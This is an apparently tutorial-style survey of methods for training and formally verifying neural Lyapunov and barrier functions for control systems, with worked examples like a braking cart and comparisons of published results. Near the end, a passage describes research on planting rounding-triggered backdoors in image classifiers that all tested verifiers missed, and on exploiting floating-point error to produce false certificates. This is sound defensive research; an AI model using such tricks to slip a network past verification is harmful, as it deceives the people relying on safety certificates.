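A smooth function can cause the same trouble over a much larger area. Since h = d − v²/8 has no margin anywhere on its edge, a verifier with slightly loose bounds has to keep splitting along the whole edge. Increasing the margin usually works better than giving the verifier more time.

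### How splitting can accept an invalid function

Bounds that are too loose slow the check, but a badly placed cut can lead to a false proof if the input is still free. The earlier diamond, h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| ≥ 0, is not invariant because no input works at its top corner. Cutting the square from −1 to 1 into four quarters through the origin makes the network affine on each quarter. With the input limited to ±10, u = −10 gives ḣ ≥ 3 on the two right-hand quarters, and u = 10 gives the same bound on the two left-hand quarters. A verifier that chooses the input separately for each piece would accept all four by a comfortable margin and wrongly certify the diamond as invariant.

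The mistake occurs at the line between the pieces. At the top corner, u = −10 pushes the state out of the right-hand quarter, where that input would have been safe, and into the left-hand one, where it isn't. The barrier theorem that Li and colleagues use excludes this case because it assumes a differentiable h. The method by Hu and colleagues does target ReLU networks with a free input, and it chooses the input piece by piece. In a trained network, however, the kinks seldom line up exactly with the sides of the boxes. The piece that contains the corner then includes slopes from both sides, and no single input satisfies them all, so the result is "unknown" instead of a false proof. A sound program should still require one input to work on both sides of a kink, or check kinks with the exact condition for regions that meet. Tanh networks avoid the problem because they have no kinks.

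### Growth with the number of states

As with dReal, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of states, so a graphics processor lets the method handle only a few more states. With eight pieces per axis, a processor that bounds 50,000 pieces at once would finish a six-state problem in six batches, but a twelve-state problem would need about 1.4 million. Adaptive splitting reduces these numbers, sometimes greatly, because most of the domain may need only coarse pieces.

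For barrier functions, checking only the boundary reduces the dimension of the region to be checked by roughly one. With 20 boxes per axis, covering the boundary takes on the order of 400 boxes for three states and 3.2 million for six. Hu and colleagues expect their method to struggle above ten states. In the Hyperlyve benchmark, α,β-CROWN reached the one-hour limit on epidemic models with seven states.

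## Training a network that will pass verification

The verifiers described so far take a finished network as input. Training determines whether that network is valid and how much work the proof takes, so researchers have begun to design training around the verifier.

### The usual loss and what it misses

The usual loss adds up violations at sampled states. For a barrier function h, a state on the edge of the set contributes max(0, −ḣ), where ḣ is the highest achievable rate of change of h. This is zero if the condition holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

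If the loss contains this penalty alone, a Lyapunov network can avoid it by making V so large that almost no state satisfies V < ρ. The loss therefore needs a second term that rewards a large set of states with V < ρ. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose states that the set should contain and penalise V where it exceeds ρ at those states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, penalise randomly drawn states outside the set until a chosen fraction lies inside.

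A loss of zero can still leave violations between the samples. Take a barrier network for the braking cart with two adjustable slopes:

h = d − s₁v − (s₂ − s₁) · ReLU(v − 4).

On the edge of the set, the best achievable ḣ is 4s₁ − v below 4 m/s and 4s₂ − v above it. Suppose the training samples have speeds of 1, 3, 5 and 7 m/s. The loss reaches zero at s₁ = 0.75 and s₂ = 1.75, and gradient descent stops there. The condition still fails between 3 and 4 m/s and between 7 and 8 m/s. More samples narrow these ranges, but eliminate them only if a sample falls exactly at the highest speed in each piece.

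A margin helps the network pass verification because it requires ḣ to be slightly positive at every sample. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* recommends starting with large margins and gradually reducing them. Its training procedure saves the weights only when no sample violates the conditions, and keeps the saved version with the largest estimated invariant set.

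### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided synthesis uses the verifier to choose new samples:

1. Train the network on the current samples.
2. Run the verifier. If it proves the conditions, stop.
3. Add the counterexamples to the samples and return to step 1.

If the loop stops, the proof is as reliable as the verifier, regardless of how the network was trained, but the loop may never stop. Suppose the cart's condition fails in a strip between 3 and 4 m/s, and the verifier always returns the midpoint of the failing strip. The first counterexample is 3.5 m/s, and training raises s₁ just enough to fix it. The strip now runs from 3.5 to 4 m/s, so the next counterexample is 3.75 m/s. Each round halves the strip but never eliminates it. If the loss instead penalizes any sample where ḣ < 0.04 m/s, the strip is eliminated after four rounds.

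A loop may also fail to end because the network is too small to represent any valid function, or because a repair in one place breaks the condition elsewhere, which is why the loop keeps its old counterexamples. The condition may also be too strict, as Yang and colleagues found with a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. When they required V to decrease throughout a large box, their search found counterexamples at every stage of training. When they required it only where V < ρ, training soon reached a point where the search found none.

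Returning more counterexamples per round can also reduce the number of rounds, because a single counterexample doesn't show how far the violation extends. If the cart's verifier returned 100 random speeds from the failing strip, the highest would typically be within about 1% of the strip's width from its top, so one round would shrink the strip about a hundredfold instead of halving it.

Yang and colleagues generate large batches of counterexamples with little computation by using a gradient search, like the one in α,β-CROWN's first stage, instead of the full verifier. This search can't prove that no violation exists, so they check the network with α,β-CROWN after training. They then use bisection on ρ, repeating the check at each step, to find the largest level that passes.

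Their method trains the controller and V together. For two systems it also trains an observer, a network that estimates the state from sensor readings. In these output-feedback problems the verifier must check every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. One of the two systems is a quadrotor that senses its height and tilt with a lidar, and its verification problem has eight variables. Yang and colleagues describe their results as the first formal guarantees for neural control with output feedback.

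Yang and colleagues also found a mistake in the verification code for a 2023 method by Junlin Wu and colleagues. The method had apparently verified a controller for PVTOL, a six-state model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, but the code had skipped parts of the box. When Yang and colleagues corrected the code, the earlier training method no longer succeeded on that system.

### Building part of the proof into the network

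Some conditions need no verification because the network's form guarantees them. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the components. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at the target. V is therefore positive definite whatever the weights are. The cost is that V must rise at least as fast as ε‖x‖ near the target, so the formula cannot represent x² exactly there. It also has kinks. This is harmless in discrete time, but Li and colleagues note that in continuous time V has to be differentiable, which makes positivity harder to build in.

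The same subtraction makes the controller output exactly u\* at the target, where u\* is the input that holds the system there. Yang and colleagues use φ_π(x) − φ_π(0) + u\*, clipped to the input limits. Without the subtraction, even a tiny error in the controller's output at the target would move the state away, and V would rise from zero. The subtraction barely reduces the network's expressiveness, because a network with a trainable constant could learn the same shift.

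Setting biases to zero, as Hyperlyve does in its first layer, is more restrictive. If every bias in a ReLU network is zero, then V(cx) = cV(x) for any positive c. V is then zero at the target without any subtraction, but all its sublevel sets are scaled copies of one another, so their shape can't adapt to dynamics that change with distance from the target.

Squared activations let Z3 check V exactly, but they restrict V to polynomials. One layer gives only a quadratic, and each further layer doubles the degree.

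### Limiting the slope of every layer

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, from July 2026, constrains the weights so that no hidden layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Scaling at the first and last layers then sets a chosen Lipschitz constant γ for the whole network. With smooth activations, this also gives an explicit limit H on the second derivatives of V, so on a box with centre m and half-widths w,

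V(x) ≥ V(m) − |∇V(m)| · w − ½H‖w‖².

The bars mean the absolute value of each component. The last term shrinks with the square of the box's width, so small boxes give accurate bounds. The limit H grows only in proportion to the number of layers for the constrained networks, but it grew much faster for ordinary networks in the paper's tests.

Multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't change what it proves, so V can be scaled down to meet a limit on its slope. The limit still makes it harder for V to be steep in one place and flat in another. For the controller, a slope limit caps the feedback gain, which is how strongly the input can respond to a small deviation. The paper trades some expressiveness for faster verification.

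The table gives average times for checking the decrease condition with a two-layer V. The new verifier ran on a GPU, while dReal ran on a CPU.

| System (number of states) | New verifier | dReal |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 0.7 s | 989 s, but over 1 h in two of four runs |
| Pole on a cart (4) | 13 s | over 4 h |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 8.4 min | over 6 h |
| SCARA robot arm (8) | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

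Going from six states to eight multiplied the time by almost 70. Using four layers instead of two also raised the time for the pole on a cart to 78 seconds. α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum but stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other three systems, so the results don't show which of the two scales better.

The certified regions are fairly large. For the pendulum, the invariant set covered 72% to 75% of the state space, compared with 23% for a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard linear controller, and 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues. However, the decrease condition excludes a ball of radius 0.3 around the target, so the proof shows only that the pendulum ends up near upright.

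Halving γ cut the time for the robot arm to 5.1 hours, but part of such a gain can come from a less precise check. The verifier accepts a condition once its bounds are within a fixed tolerance, and a flatter V makes the values being checked smaller relative to that tolerance. According to the paper, a much smaller γ would merely reduce the relative precision. The tolerance is harmless only if the required rate of decrease exceeds it everywhere outside the excluded ball.

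### Certified training

A network can satisfy every condition by a comfortable margin and still take hours to verify, because the verifier's bounds on it are loose. Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the loss. Linear bound propagation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the worst value that the verifier can't rule out on a box.

For the cart network, interval bounds on the box from 0 to 4 m/s give ḣ ≥ 4s₁ − 4. Minimising the violation of this bound brings s₁ to 1 without any sample at 4 m/s. The same procedure on the box from 4 to 8 m/s gives s₂ = 2, and the resulting network is cart network B.

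Training on a single box from 0 to 8 m/s works much worse. The bound then combines the lower slope with the top speed, giving 4s₁ − 8, which pushes s₁ to 2. The resulting network is valid, but the loose bound means the cart would have to keep 16 m from the wall at top speed when 12 m would be enough.

CT-BaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, splits boxes during training. It starts with a coarse grid and computes a bound on the violation in every box. After each pass through the data, it cuts every unproved box in two along the axis that gives the lowest loss. The loss also includes a small penalty on violations found by gradient search, which removes obvious counterexamples early. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. At the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 95.6% of them, and α,β-CROWN settled the rest by splitting them further.

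The final check can reuse the boxes, starting from them instead of from the whole domain. The proof remains sound because the boxes together cover the domain. For the lidar quadrotor, this reduced verification time from more than 12 hours to 0.8 hours.

The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues. All CT-BaB times are for runs that use the stored boxes. The region sizes are volumes in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

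| System (variables) | Region: Yang | Region: Shi | Verification: Yang | Verification: Shi | Total: Yang | Total: Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Path tracking (2) | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only (4) | 6.3 | 12.2 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 3.3 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
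| Quadrotor with lidar (8) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

Shi and colleagues report an 80-fold reduction in verification time for the planar quadrotor. Training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time rose, but the certified region was 16 times as large. On the lidar quadrotor, the method cut the total time by more than two-thirds.

In high dimensions, a modest increase in width greatly increases volume. The lidar quadrotor's region is 164 times as large as before, but because it has eight dimensions, making it 1.9 times as wide along each axis would be enough to produce that ratio. The region fills about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues chose, while the planar quadrotor's region fills about 1% of its box and the pendulum's fills 88%.

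CT-BaB also produced a verified controller for PVTOL, the system on which the corrected 2023 method had failed. The final check took 16 seconds.

### Finding the boundary with Zubov's equation

The methods above search for a large region by trial and error, although simulation can show where the true boundary lies. Along a trajectory that converges to the target, Zubov's equation gives

W(x) = 1 − e^(−I),

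where I is the integral of Ψ along the trajectory from x. If the trajectory never converges, the integral grows without limit and W equals 1. Simulating from a state therefore shows both whether it belongs to the region of attraction and how close it is to the boundary.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* uses this idea to choose training states for a controller and a Lyapunov function in continuous time. The first stage expands the training domain as the estimated region grows, and the second removes the remaining violations with counterexamples. A training domain fixed in advance may be too small, which limits the region, or too large, which wastes samples on states that no controller can stabilise. The simulations only guide the training, so a verifier must still provide the final guarantee.

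### Barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi value functions

For barrier functions, *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* uses branch and bound inside the training loop. It draws new training states from the boxes on which the verifier could not prove the conditions, whereas CT-BaB minimises the bound.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can be used to choose the function's shape. Let ℓ(x) measure how far a state is from violating the safety limit, such as the cart's distance from the wall. The value function V(x) is the smallest ℓ the system will encounter from x onwards, under the control that makes this minimum as large as possible. The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those from which the system can stay safe. For the cart, the best strategy is full braking, which gives V = d − v²/8, the largest valid barrier function.

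In general, V solves a partial differential equation:

min{ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x) · f(x, u)} = 0.

The number of grid points needed to solve this equation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers train networks to reduce the equation's error at sampled states. A small average error doesn't prove that the system is safe. Safety requires only that V ≤ ℓ and that V satisfies the barrier condition, so V doesn't have to solve the equation exactly. A verifier can check both inequalities and return counterexamples for further training.

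A network that matched the exact solution perfectly would leave the verifier no margin, because the best achievable rate of change of V is zero wherever V is below ℓ. Assuming a slightly weaker actuator during training creates a margin, as computing h for a weaker brake did for the cart, and shrinks the protected set only slightly.

### What repeated counterexamples suggest

The location of the counterexamples often indicates what is wrong. The table gives rules of thumb.

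| Where counterexamples keep appearing | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Near the equilibrium | The controller doesn't hold the target exactly, or the margin is smaller than the solver's tolerance | Subtract the networks' values at the target; exclude a small neighbourhood and cover it with a quadratic |
| At the edge of the domain | The condition includes states from which trajectories leave the box | Require the decrease only where V < ρ; lower ρ or enlarge the box |
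| Where the input is at its limit | The set contains states from which the actuators can't recover | Shrink the set; apply the real input limits during training |
| Scattered everywhere | The network is too small or too steep, or the code contains an error | Test the code on a function known to be valid; start with a small box; penalise large weights, then try a larger network |
| Nowhere, but the verifier returns "unknown" | The bounds are too loose or the margin is too thin | Add a margin; use certified training |

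The cart with b = 5 shows why the inputs are worth checking before retraining. Every counterexample on the edge of its set remains one under full braking, so more samples can't help and the set itself has to change. In the last row, if the verifier works region by region, a regulariser like SEEV's may also help by reducing the number of boundary regions.

### When to use a formula instead

If a quadratic already covers the states where the machine will operate, a larger region has no practical value. If the formula is known from physics, as it is for a stopping distance, training a network to approximate it only makes the proof harder. A formula is also better if counterexamples persist after the trainer has corrected the set, the margin and the network's size.

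Shi and colleagues follow this advice in part, even for the largest systems in the comparison above. They use a neural V for the pendulum and path tracking, but a quadratic V for the cart-pole, PVTOL and both quadrotors. The controllers are small networks with eight units per hidden layer. The results for the systems with a quadratic V show that α,β-CROWN can verify neural controllers, but they are little evidence that a neural energy function helps for systems of that size.

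Designers who want a formula can ask a language model to propose one. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on 100 systems with one to eight states, 68 of which also need a controller. A program checks each proposed formula on 5,000 sampled states. If the formula passes, an SMT solver tries to prove that it satisfies the conditions.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | ChatGPT-4o |
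|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 41% | 17% |
| Full system | 90% | 46% |

The full system shows the model a solved example similar to the new problem, then returns any violated conditions and counterexamples so it can try again. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with a language model in place of gradient descent. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system solved 49 problems at the first attempt, only eight more than the single prompt did. Its other 41 successes came on later attempts, so feedback from the verifier seems to matter more than the example.

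We can infer little about difficult machines from the 90% figure, because some of the published examples are easy. In one, the state shrinks to a hundredth of its size at every step, so almost any function that grows with the size of the state will decrease. Another has four states and a separate, unlimited input for each, which removes the constraint that usually decides whether a barrier function is valid. The software may also replace functions such as sines with Taylor approximations before calling the solver, and the resulting proof covers the original control system only if it accounts for the approximation error.

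The ten unsolved problems have strongly nonlinear dynamics, some combining trigonometric and exponential terms. For some, the model found no valid formula, and for others, the solver ran out of time on the model's proposed formula. Both language models are well behind current ones, so newer models may propose better formulas, but the solver's limits would remain.

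## Certifying when the dynamics are uncertain or random

The conditions in the earlier sections require the dynamics f to be exact. But brakes wear, tyres slip, and sometimes engineers have only a model fitted to data. The guarantee a certificate can provide then depends on what the engineer knows about the error in f.

| What the engineer knows | What has to hold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on the error | The usual condition, for every error within the bound | Certainty |
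| The probability distribution of the disturbance | A condition on the function's expected next value | An upper limit on the probability of failure |
| Only samples of the system's behaviour | The usual condition, at every sample | An upper limit on the share of states that break it, at a stated confidence |

### A bounded error becomes a margin

Suppose the true next state is f̂(x) + w, where f̂ is the model and no component of the error w is larger than ε. For every x in the box and every such w, the verifier must then prove

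V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(f̂(x) + w) ≤ max{(1 − κ)V(x), c₁} and f̂(x) + w is in the box.

No function can satisfy the ordinary decrease condition at the target, because V is zero there and a disturbance can push the state away. The proof therefore uses a level c₁ < ρ and shows only practical stability, meaning that the state reaches the neighbourhood V ≤ c₁.

A verifier can treat w as extra variables, but a six-state system then becomes a twelve-variable problem. A margin avoids this. In continuous time, the true velocity is f = f̂ + w, so

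∇V · f = ∇V · f̂ + ∇V · w ≤ ∇V · f̂ + ‖∇V‖ ‖w‖.

V decreases along the real motion if, along the modelled motion, it falls faster than the size of its gradient times the model error.

For the braking cart, suppose the real deceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.4 m/s². Full braking then delivers at least 3.6 m/s², so h = d − v²/(2b) is valid for b ≤ 3.6, and the cart needs 8.9 m to stop from top speed instead of 8 m. The margin gives the same limit on b. At b = 3.6, the best ḣ in the model is v/9, which equals the size of the gradient of h with respect to speed, v/3.6, multiplied by 0.4.

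A single margin for the whole region would have to use the largest gradient, which occurs at 8 m/s and gives a margin of 0.89 m/s. The best ḣ approaches zero as the cart slows down, so no value of b would pass near standstill. A margin that varies with the state is better.

If the input has not yet been chosen, a single input must also work for every possible error, because the controller has to act before the error is known.

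### Bounding the error of a learned model

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) applies this margin to systems whose equations are unknown. One network learns the dynamics from samples. A second, with six hidden units, represents V and is trained together with a controller. dReal then checks that V̇ < −β along the learned dynamics, outside a small ball around the target.

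The margin β has to exceed the largest gradient of V times the model error. To bound that error between samples, suppose every relevant pair of state and input lies within δ of a sample. The true dynamics change by at most K_f δ over that distance and the learned dynamics by at most K_f̂ δ, where the K's are Lipschitz constants. If the largest error at any sample is a, then

‖f − f̂‖ ≤ K_f δ + a + K_f̂ δ.

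For a vehicle following a circular path, the three terms are 0.0045, 0.007 and 0.0108, which add up to 0.0223. The gradient of V is at most 4.43, so the margin must be at least 0.099, and Zhou and colleagues use 0.1.

This calculation takes δ = 10⁻⁴. The problem has two state variables and an input between −5 and 5, so filling the space would take about 5 trillion balls of that radius. The uniform random sampling that Zhou and colleagues describe can't realistically reach this density, so δ is better read as an assumption than as a property of the data. Sampling only the inputs that the final controller chooses would reduce the number of balls to hundreds of millions.

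The method also assumes that the designer knows K_f and the linearisation at the target, and that the measurements contain no noise. In all three of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the verified V also worked for the true equations, which they had for comparison.

If the designer does know the equations and wants a network only as a simpler substitute, a verifier can prove the error bound. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, do this by splitting the domain into boxes:

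1. On each box, replace f with its tangent at the centre, plus a range that covers the remaining error.
2. Ask a network verifier whether f̂ can differ from this enclosure of f by more than ε.
3. If it finds such a state, compare f̂ with the true f there, and split the box if the violation isn't real.

Once the bound holds, every trajectory of f is also a trajectory of f̂ + w for some error w of size at most ε, as long as it stays in the domain. A robust certificate for the network therefore also holds for the original equations. The bound can differ from box to box, which is useful when the certificate's margin varies with the state.

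The method certified networks with three layers of 64 units for all ten test systems, which have up to seven dimensions, and took at most 95 seconds on each. dReal reached the one-hour limit on eight of them. Larger networks still take a long time. Certifying that a five-layer network with 128 units per layer stays within 0.6 of one with 1,024 units per layer took 89 hours.

Another test shows why an average error cannot replace a bound. A network that predicts 50 steps of a trajectory had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, well below the tolerance of 0.1, yet Mathiesen and colleagues found 29 counterexamples. They could still certify 99.03% of the domain, so an engineer could restrict the system to that part.

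A bound of this kind does not show that the original equations describe the machine, and the tests of MIND-SIS did not settle that either.

### Random disturbances

Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so a condition that must hold for every disturbance would always fail. The certificate can instead give an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Consider a vehicle that keeps to its lane. Let x be its sideways offset in metres, with

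x⁺ = 0.9x + w,

where x⁺ is the next offset and w is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The vehicle starts within 0.1 m of the centre and leaves the lane at |x| = 1.

A stochastic barrier function B has to meet four conditions:

- B ≥ 0 everywhere;
- B ≤ η at every starting state;
- B ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
- from every safe state x, the expected next value of B is at most B(x) + c.

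To see what these conditions prove, imagine freezing the system as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of B starts at η or less and rises by at most c per step, so after N steps it is at most η + cN. In every run that has reached an unsafe state, B is at least 1, and in every other run it is at least 0. The expected value of B is therefore at least the probability that the system has reached an unsafe state, so

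probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps ≤ η + cN.

For the vehicle, one candidate is B = x². At the start, B is at most 0.01, so η = 0.01. The expected next value of B is 0.81x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. Over 100 steps, the probability of leaving the lane is at most 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.02. This bound grows with time and becomes useless after 9,900 steps, when it reaches 1.

This bound is far above the true probability because x² is a poor choice of barrier. With B = e^(20(x² − 1)), η is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and c is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so the bound for 100 steps is about 3 in a billion. Changing only the function lowered the bound by a factor of nearly seven million, which is a good reason to search a large family of functions, such as neural networks.

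### Neural stochastic barriers

Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 128 units as stochastic barriers. Their verifier uses linear bounds and splitting. To bound the expected next value of the barrier B, it divides the possible noise values into cells, bounds B on each cell, multiplies each bound by the cell's probability, and sums the results. The table compares the certified probability of staying safe with the best result from sum-of-squares polynomials of degree up to 15.

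| System (number of states) | Polynomial barrier | Neural barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (2) | 0.99976 | 0.99997 |
| Polynomial (2) | 0.681 | 0.992 |
| Dubins car (3) | no useful bound | 0.870 |

Each neural barrier took a few hours, while the polynomial for the linear system took minutes. On that system, the network reduced the certified risk from 0.024% to 0.003%. For the car, the certificate still allows a failure probability of up to 13%, although the true probability may be much lower.

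These figures leave out runs that jump out of the domain, which the paper's definition of safety counts as failures. To handle normally distributed noise, the method sets B to zero outside the domain, so these runs add nothing to the bound. Setting B to 1 there would include them.

All these results apply to a limited number of steps. If c = 0, the expected value of B never rises, so B is a supermartingale and the limit η holds for all time. But normally distributed noise can always produce a very large disturbance. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti point out that under such noise the system will eventually enter any unsafe region with probability 1.

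Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) show in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* that the same bound works if the dynamics are a network and the barrier is a polynomial. If the certified probability is too low, their method computes corrective inputs for the regions that contribute most to the risk. The guarantee covers the learned model with its assumed noise, so any further model error needs a separate margin.

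### Very high probabilities

A reach-avoid supermartingale V proves that, with probability at least p, the system reaches a target set before any unsafe state, with no limit on how long this takes. V must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. From any state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step must be lower than its current value.

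For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If the two sets are one unit apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least 999,999. A verifier that combines a grid with a Lipschitz constant would then need an extremely fine grid.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* reduces the range by training the network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. If W is this logarithm, the decrease condition becomes

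log E[e^(W(next state))] ≤ W(x) − ε, for some ε > 0,

where E is the expected value. The lane example has the same structure. Between the starting region and the edge of the lane, the exponential barrier grows about 400-million-fold, but its logarithm, 20(x² − 1), rises only from −19.8 to 0.

In one example with p = 99.99%, the logarithm allows a grid more than 60 times coarser along each axis. The method also computes tighter bounds on Lipschitz constants by weighting each unit according to its effect on later layers and by writing ReLU(z) as the average of z and |z|. For a small example network, this lowers the bound from 10 to 4, the exact value. With both improvements, the method verified controllers at probabilities up to 99.9999%. It assumes bounded noise, which makes a guarantee without a time limit possible.

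In continuous time, the expected change in B also depends on its curvature, because the effects of random pushes in opposite directions don't cancel out when B is curved. In the lane example, this effect produces the extra 0.0001. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) trains networks for this setting and verifies them with interval bounds. In one of its examples, a neural controller has to keep a randomly disturbed inverted pendulum out of unsafe states, bring it to a target region and keep it there.

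### When there are only samples

Without a usable model or a bound on its error, an engineer can still test a candidate on the machine or a simulator. Suppose the candidate is already fixed, and the engineer draws 10,000 independent states and finds no violation. If a fraction q of all states broke the condition, the chance of this result would be

(1 − q)^10,000 ≤ e^(−10,000q),

which is below one in a million once q exceeds 0.138%. At a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, fewer than 0.14% of states therefore break the condition. Neither the number of state variables nor the size of the network appears in the calculation, so the method works for systems that no verifier can handle.

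The samples must be new, because training adapts the network to the samples it uses. If an engineer uses the same 10,000 samples to choose among 1,000 candidates and to certify the chosen one, the limit rises to 0.21%. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible versions, and allowing for all of them in the same way leaves no guarantee.

The scenario approach gives guarantees for functions fitted to the same samples. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that for convex problems the guarantee depends on the number of adjustable parameters. With ten parameters and 10,000 samples, the limit is about 0.33% at the same confidence. Training a network is not a convex problem, so extensions of the theory instead count the samples in a subset from which the same training procedure would produce the same network.

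Conformal prediction works even when some samples violate the condition. The engineer gives each new sample a score, such as the amount by which the condition fails, and sorts the scores. With 9,999 samples, the next state drawn from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the 9,900th smallest score, so the engineer can use that 9,900th score as a margin. The 1% limit applies to the average over all the sample sets the engineer might have drawn, so the risk for a particular set can be higher.

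### Why a sampling guarantee is weaker than a proof

The permitted violations may lie where they do the most harm. For the cart, with distances up to 20 m and speeds up to 8 m/s, 0.14% of the state space is enough to cover a strip 2.8 cm wide along the whole edge of the protected set. Every cart leaving the set has to cross that strip, and the barrier condition could fail everywhere in it. For this reason, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti describe sampling as a way to validate a certificate rather than certify it.

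A Lipschitz constant limits how deep a hidden violation can be, because a deeper violation must extend over a larger region. If the samples come uniformly from a unit cube and the condition has Lipschitz constant L, the 0.14% limit rules out violations deeper than 0.042L in two dimensions. In six dimensions, it rules out only those deeper than 0.51L, which is rarely useful.

The guarantee also depends on where the samples come from. If some states are up to ten times as likely in operation as they were in sampling, the limit rises from 0.14% to 1.4%. A controller that repeatedly drives the machine to the edge of the set can easily change these likelihoods by more than a factor of ten.

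A limit on the share of bad states doesn't limit the share of bad runs either, since every run might pass through the same small region. Testing whole runs avoids this problem. If 10,000 independent runs of 100 steps all stay safe, then at the same confidence fewer than 0.14% of runs from the same distribution of starting states will fail within 100 steps. This result comes directly from the simulated or recorded runs and would hold without any energy function. It also covers only the first 100 steps, whereas an invariance proof has no time limit.

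## From a verified inequality to a safety claim about a real system

A verifier proves a theorem about a mathematical model. In the model of the braking cart, the brake responds instantly, the sensors measure d and v exactly, and the network's arithmetic never rounds. None of this is true of a real cart. Engineers can cover most of the differences with extra distance, as they can for a brake that is weaker than its model, but they first have to quantify each one.

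### Rounding in the deployed network

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. In single precision, the default in most machine-learning software, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Most verifiers prove statements about the network in exact arithmetic, so the network they certify differs slightly from the one that runs.

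For a small network with ordinary weights, rounding errors are tiny. Computing h for cart network B in single precision gives errors of a few millionths of a metre, while the version with a 1% margin has 0.04 m/s to spare. But rounding errors depend on how the network is written, not just on the function it represents. Suppose one layer adds 10⁸ to h and the next subtracts it again. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so every h between −4 and 4 m comes out as 0. A cart 9 m from the wall at 8 m/s, which is 3 m closer than network B allows, would appear to be exactly on the edge of the safe set.

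Published attacks use the same weakness on image classifiers. These classifiers are verified for robustness, which means that no change to an image below a given size alters its class. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, darkened images until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then made random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to the nearby image closest to being misclassified until rounding changed its class.

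Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted backdoors activated by rounding. One used a sum like the one above to detect the number format. The network classified 98% of test images correctly in one format and 0.1% in the other, and all ten verifier configurations in the study missed the backdoor. Another depended on the order of additions. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, it was active when the network processed images one at a time but not in batches of ten.

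Sabotage of this kind is a concern when the network comes from someone else, as in the vendor-and-regulator setting of Song and colleagues. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much worse it is than accidental rounding by testing a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has itself been formally verified. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for image changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search at the usual sizes found none. Murray then added a constant of one million or more to the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9% of those for colour photographs, although the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

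To account for rounding, Murray computes a separate bound on how far it can move the outputs, and certifies an image only if its margin also covers that bound. The proof applies only to classifiers with activations that a computer evaluates exactly, such as ReLU, so it excludes tanh networks.

None of these experiments tested an energy function. The effect of rounding depends on how the energy function is used. If the controller is fixed, V appears only in the proof, so rounding affects only the controller's commands. The proof can account for this by allowing a small input disturbance. A safety filter evaluates h and its gradient at every step, so the rounding error in both must be bounded.

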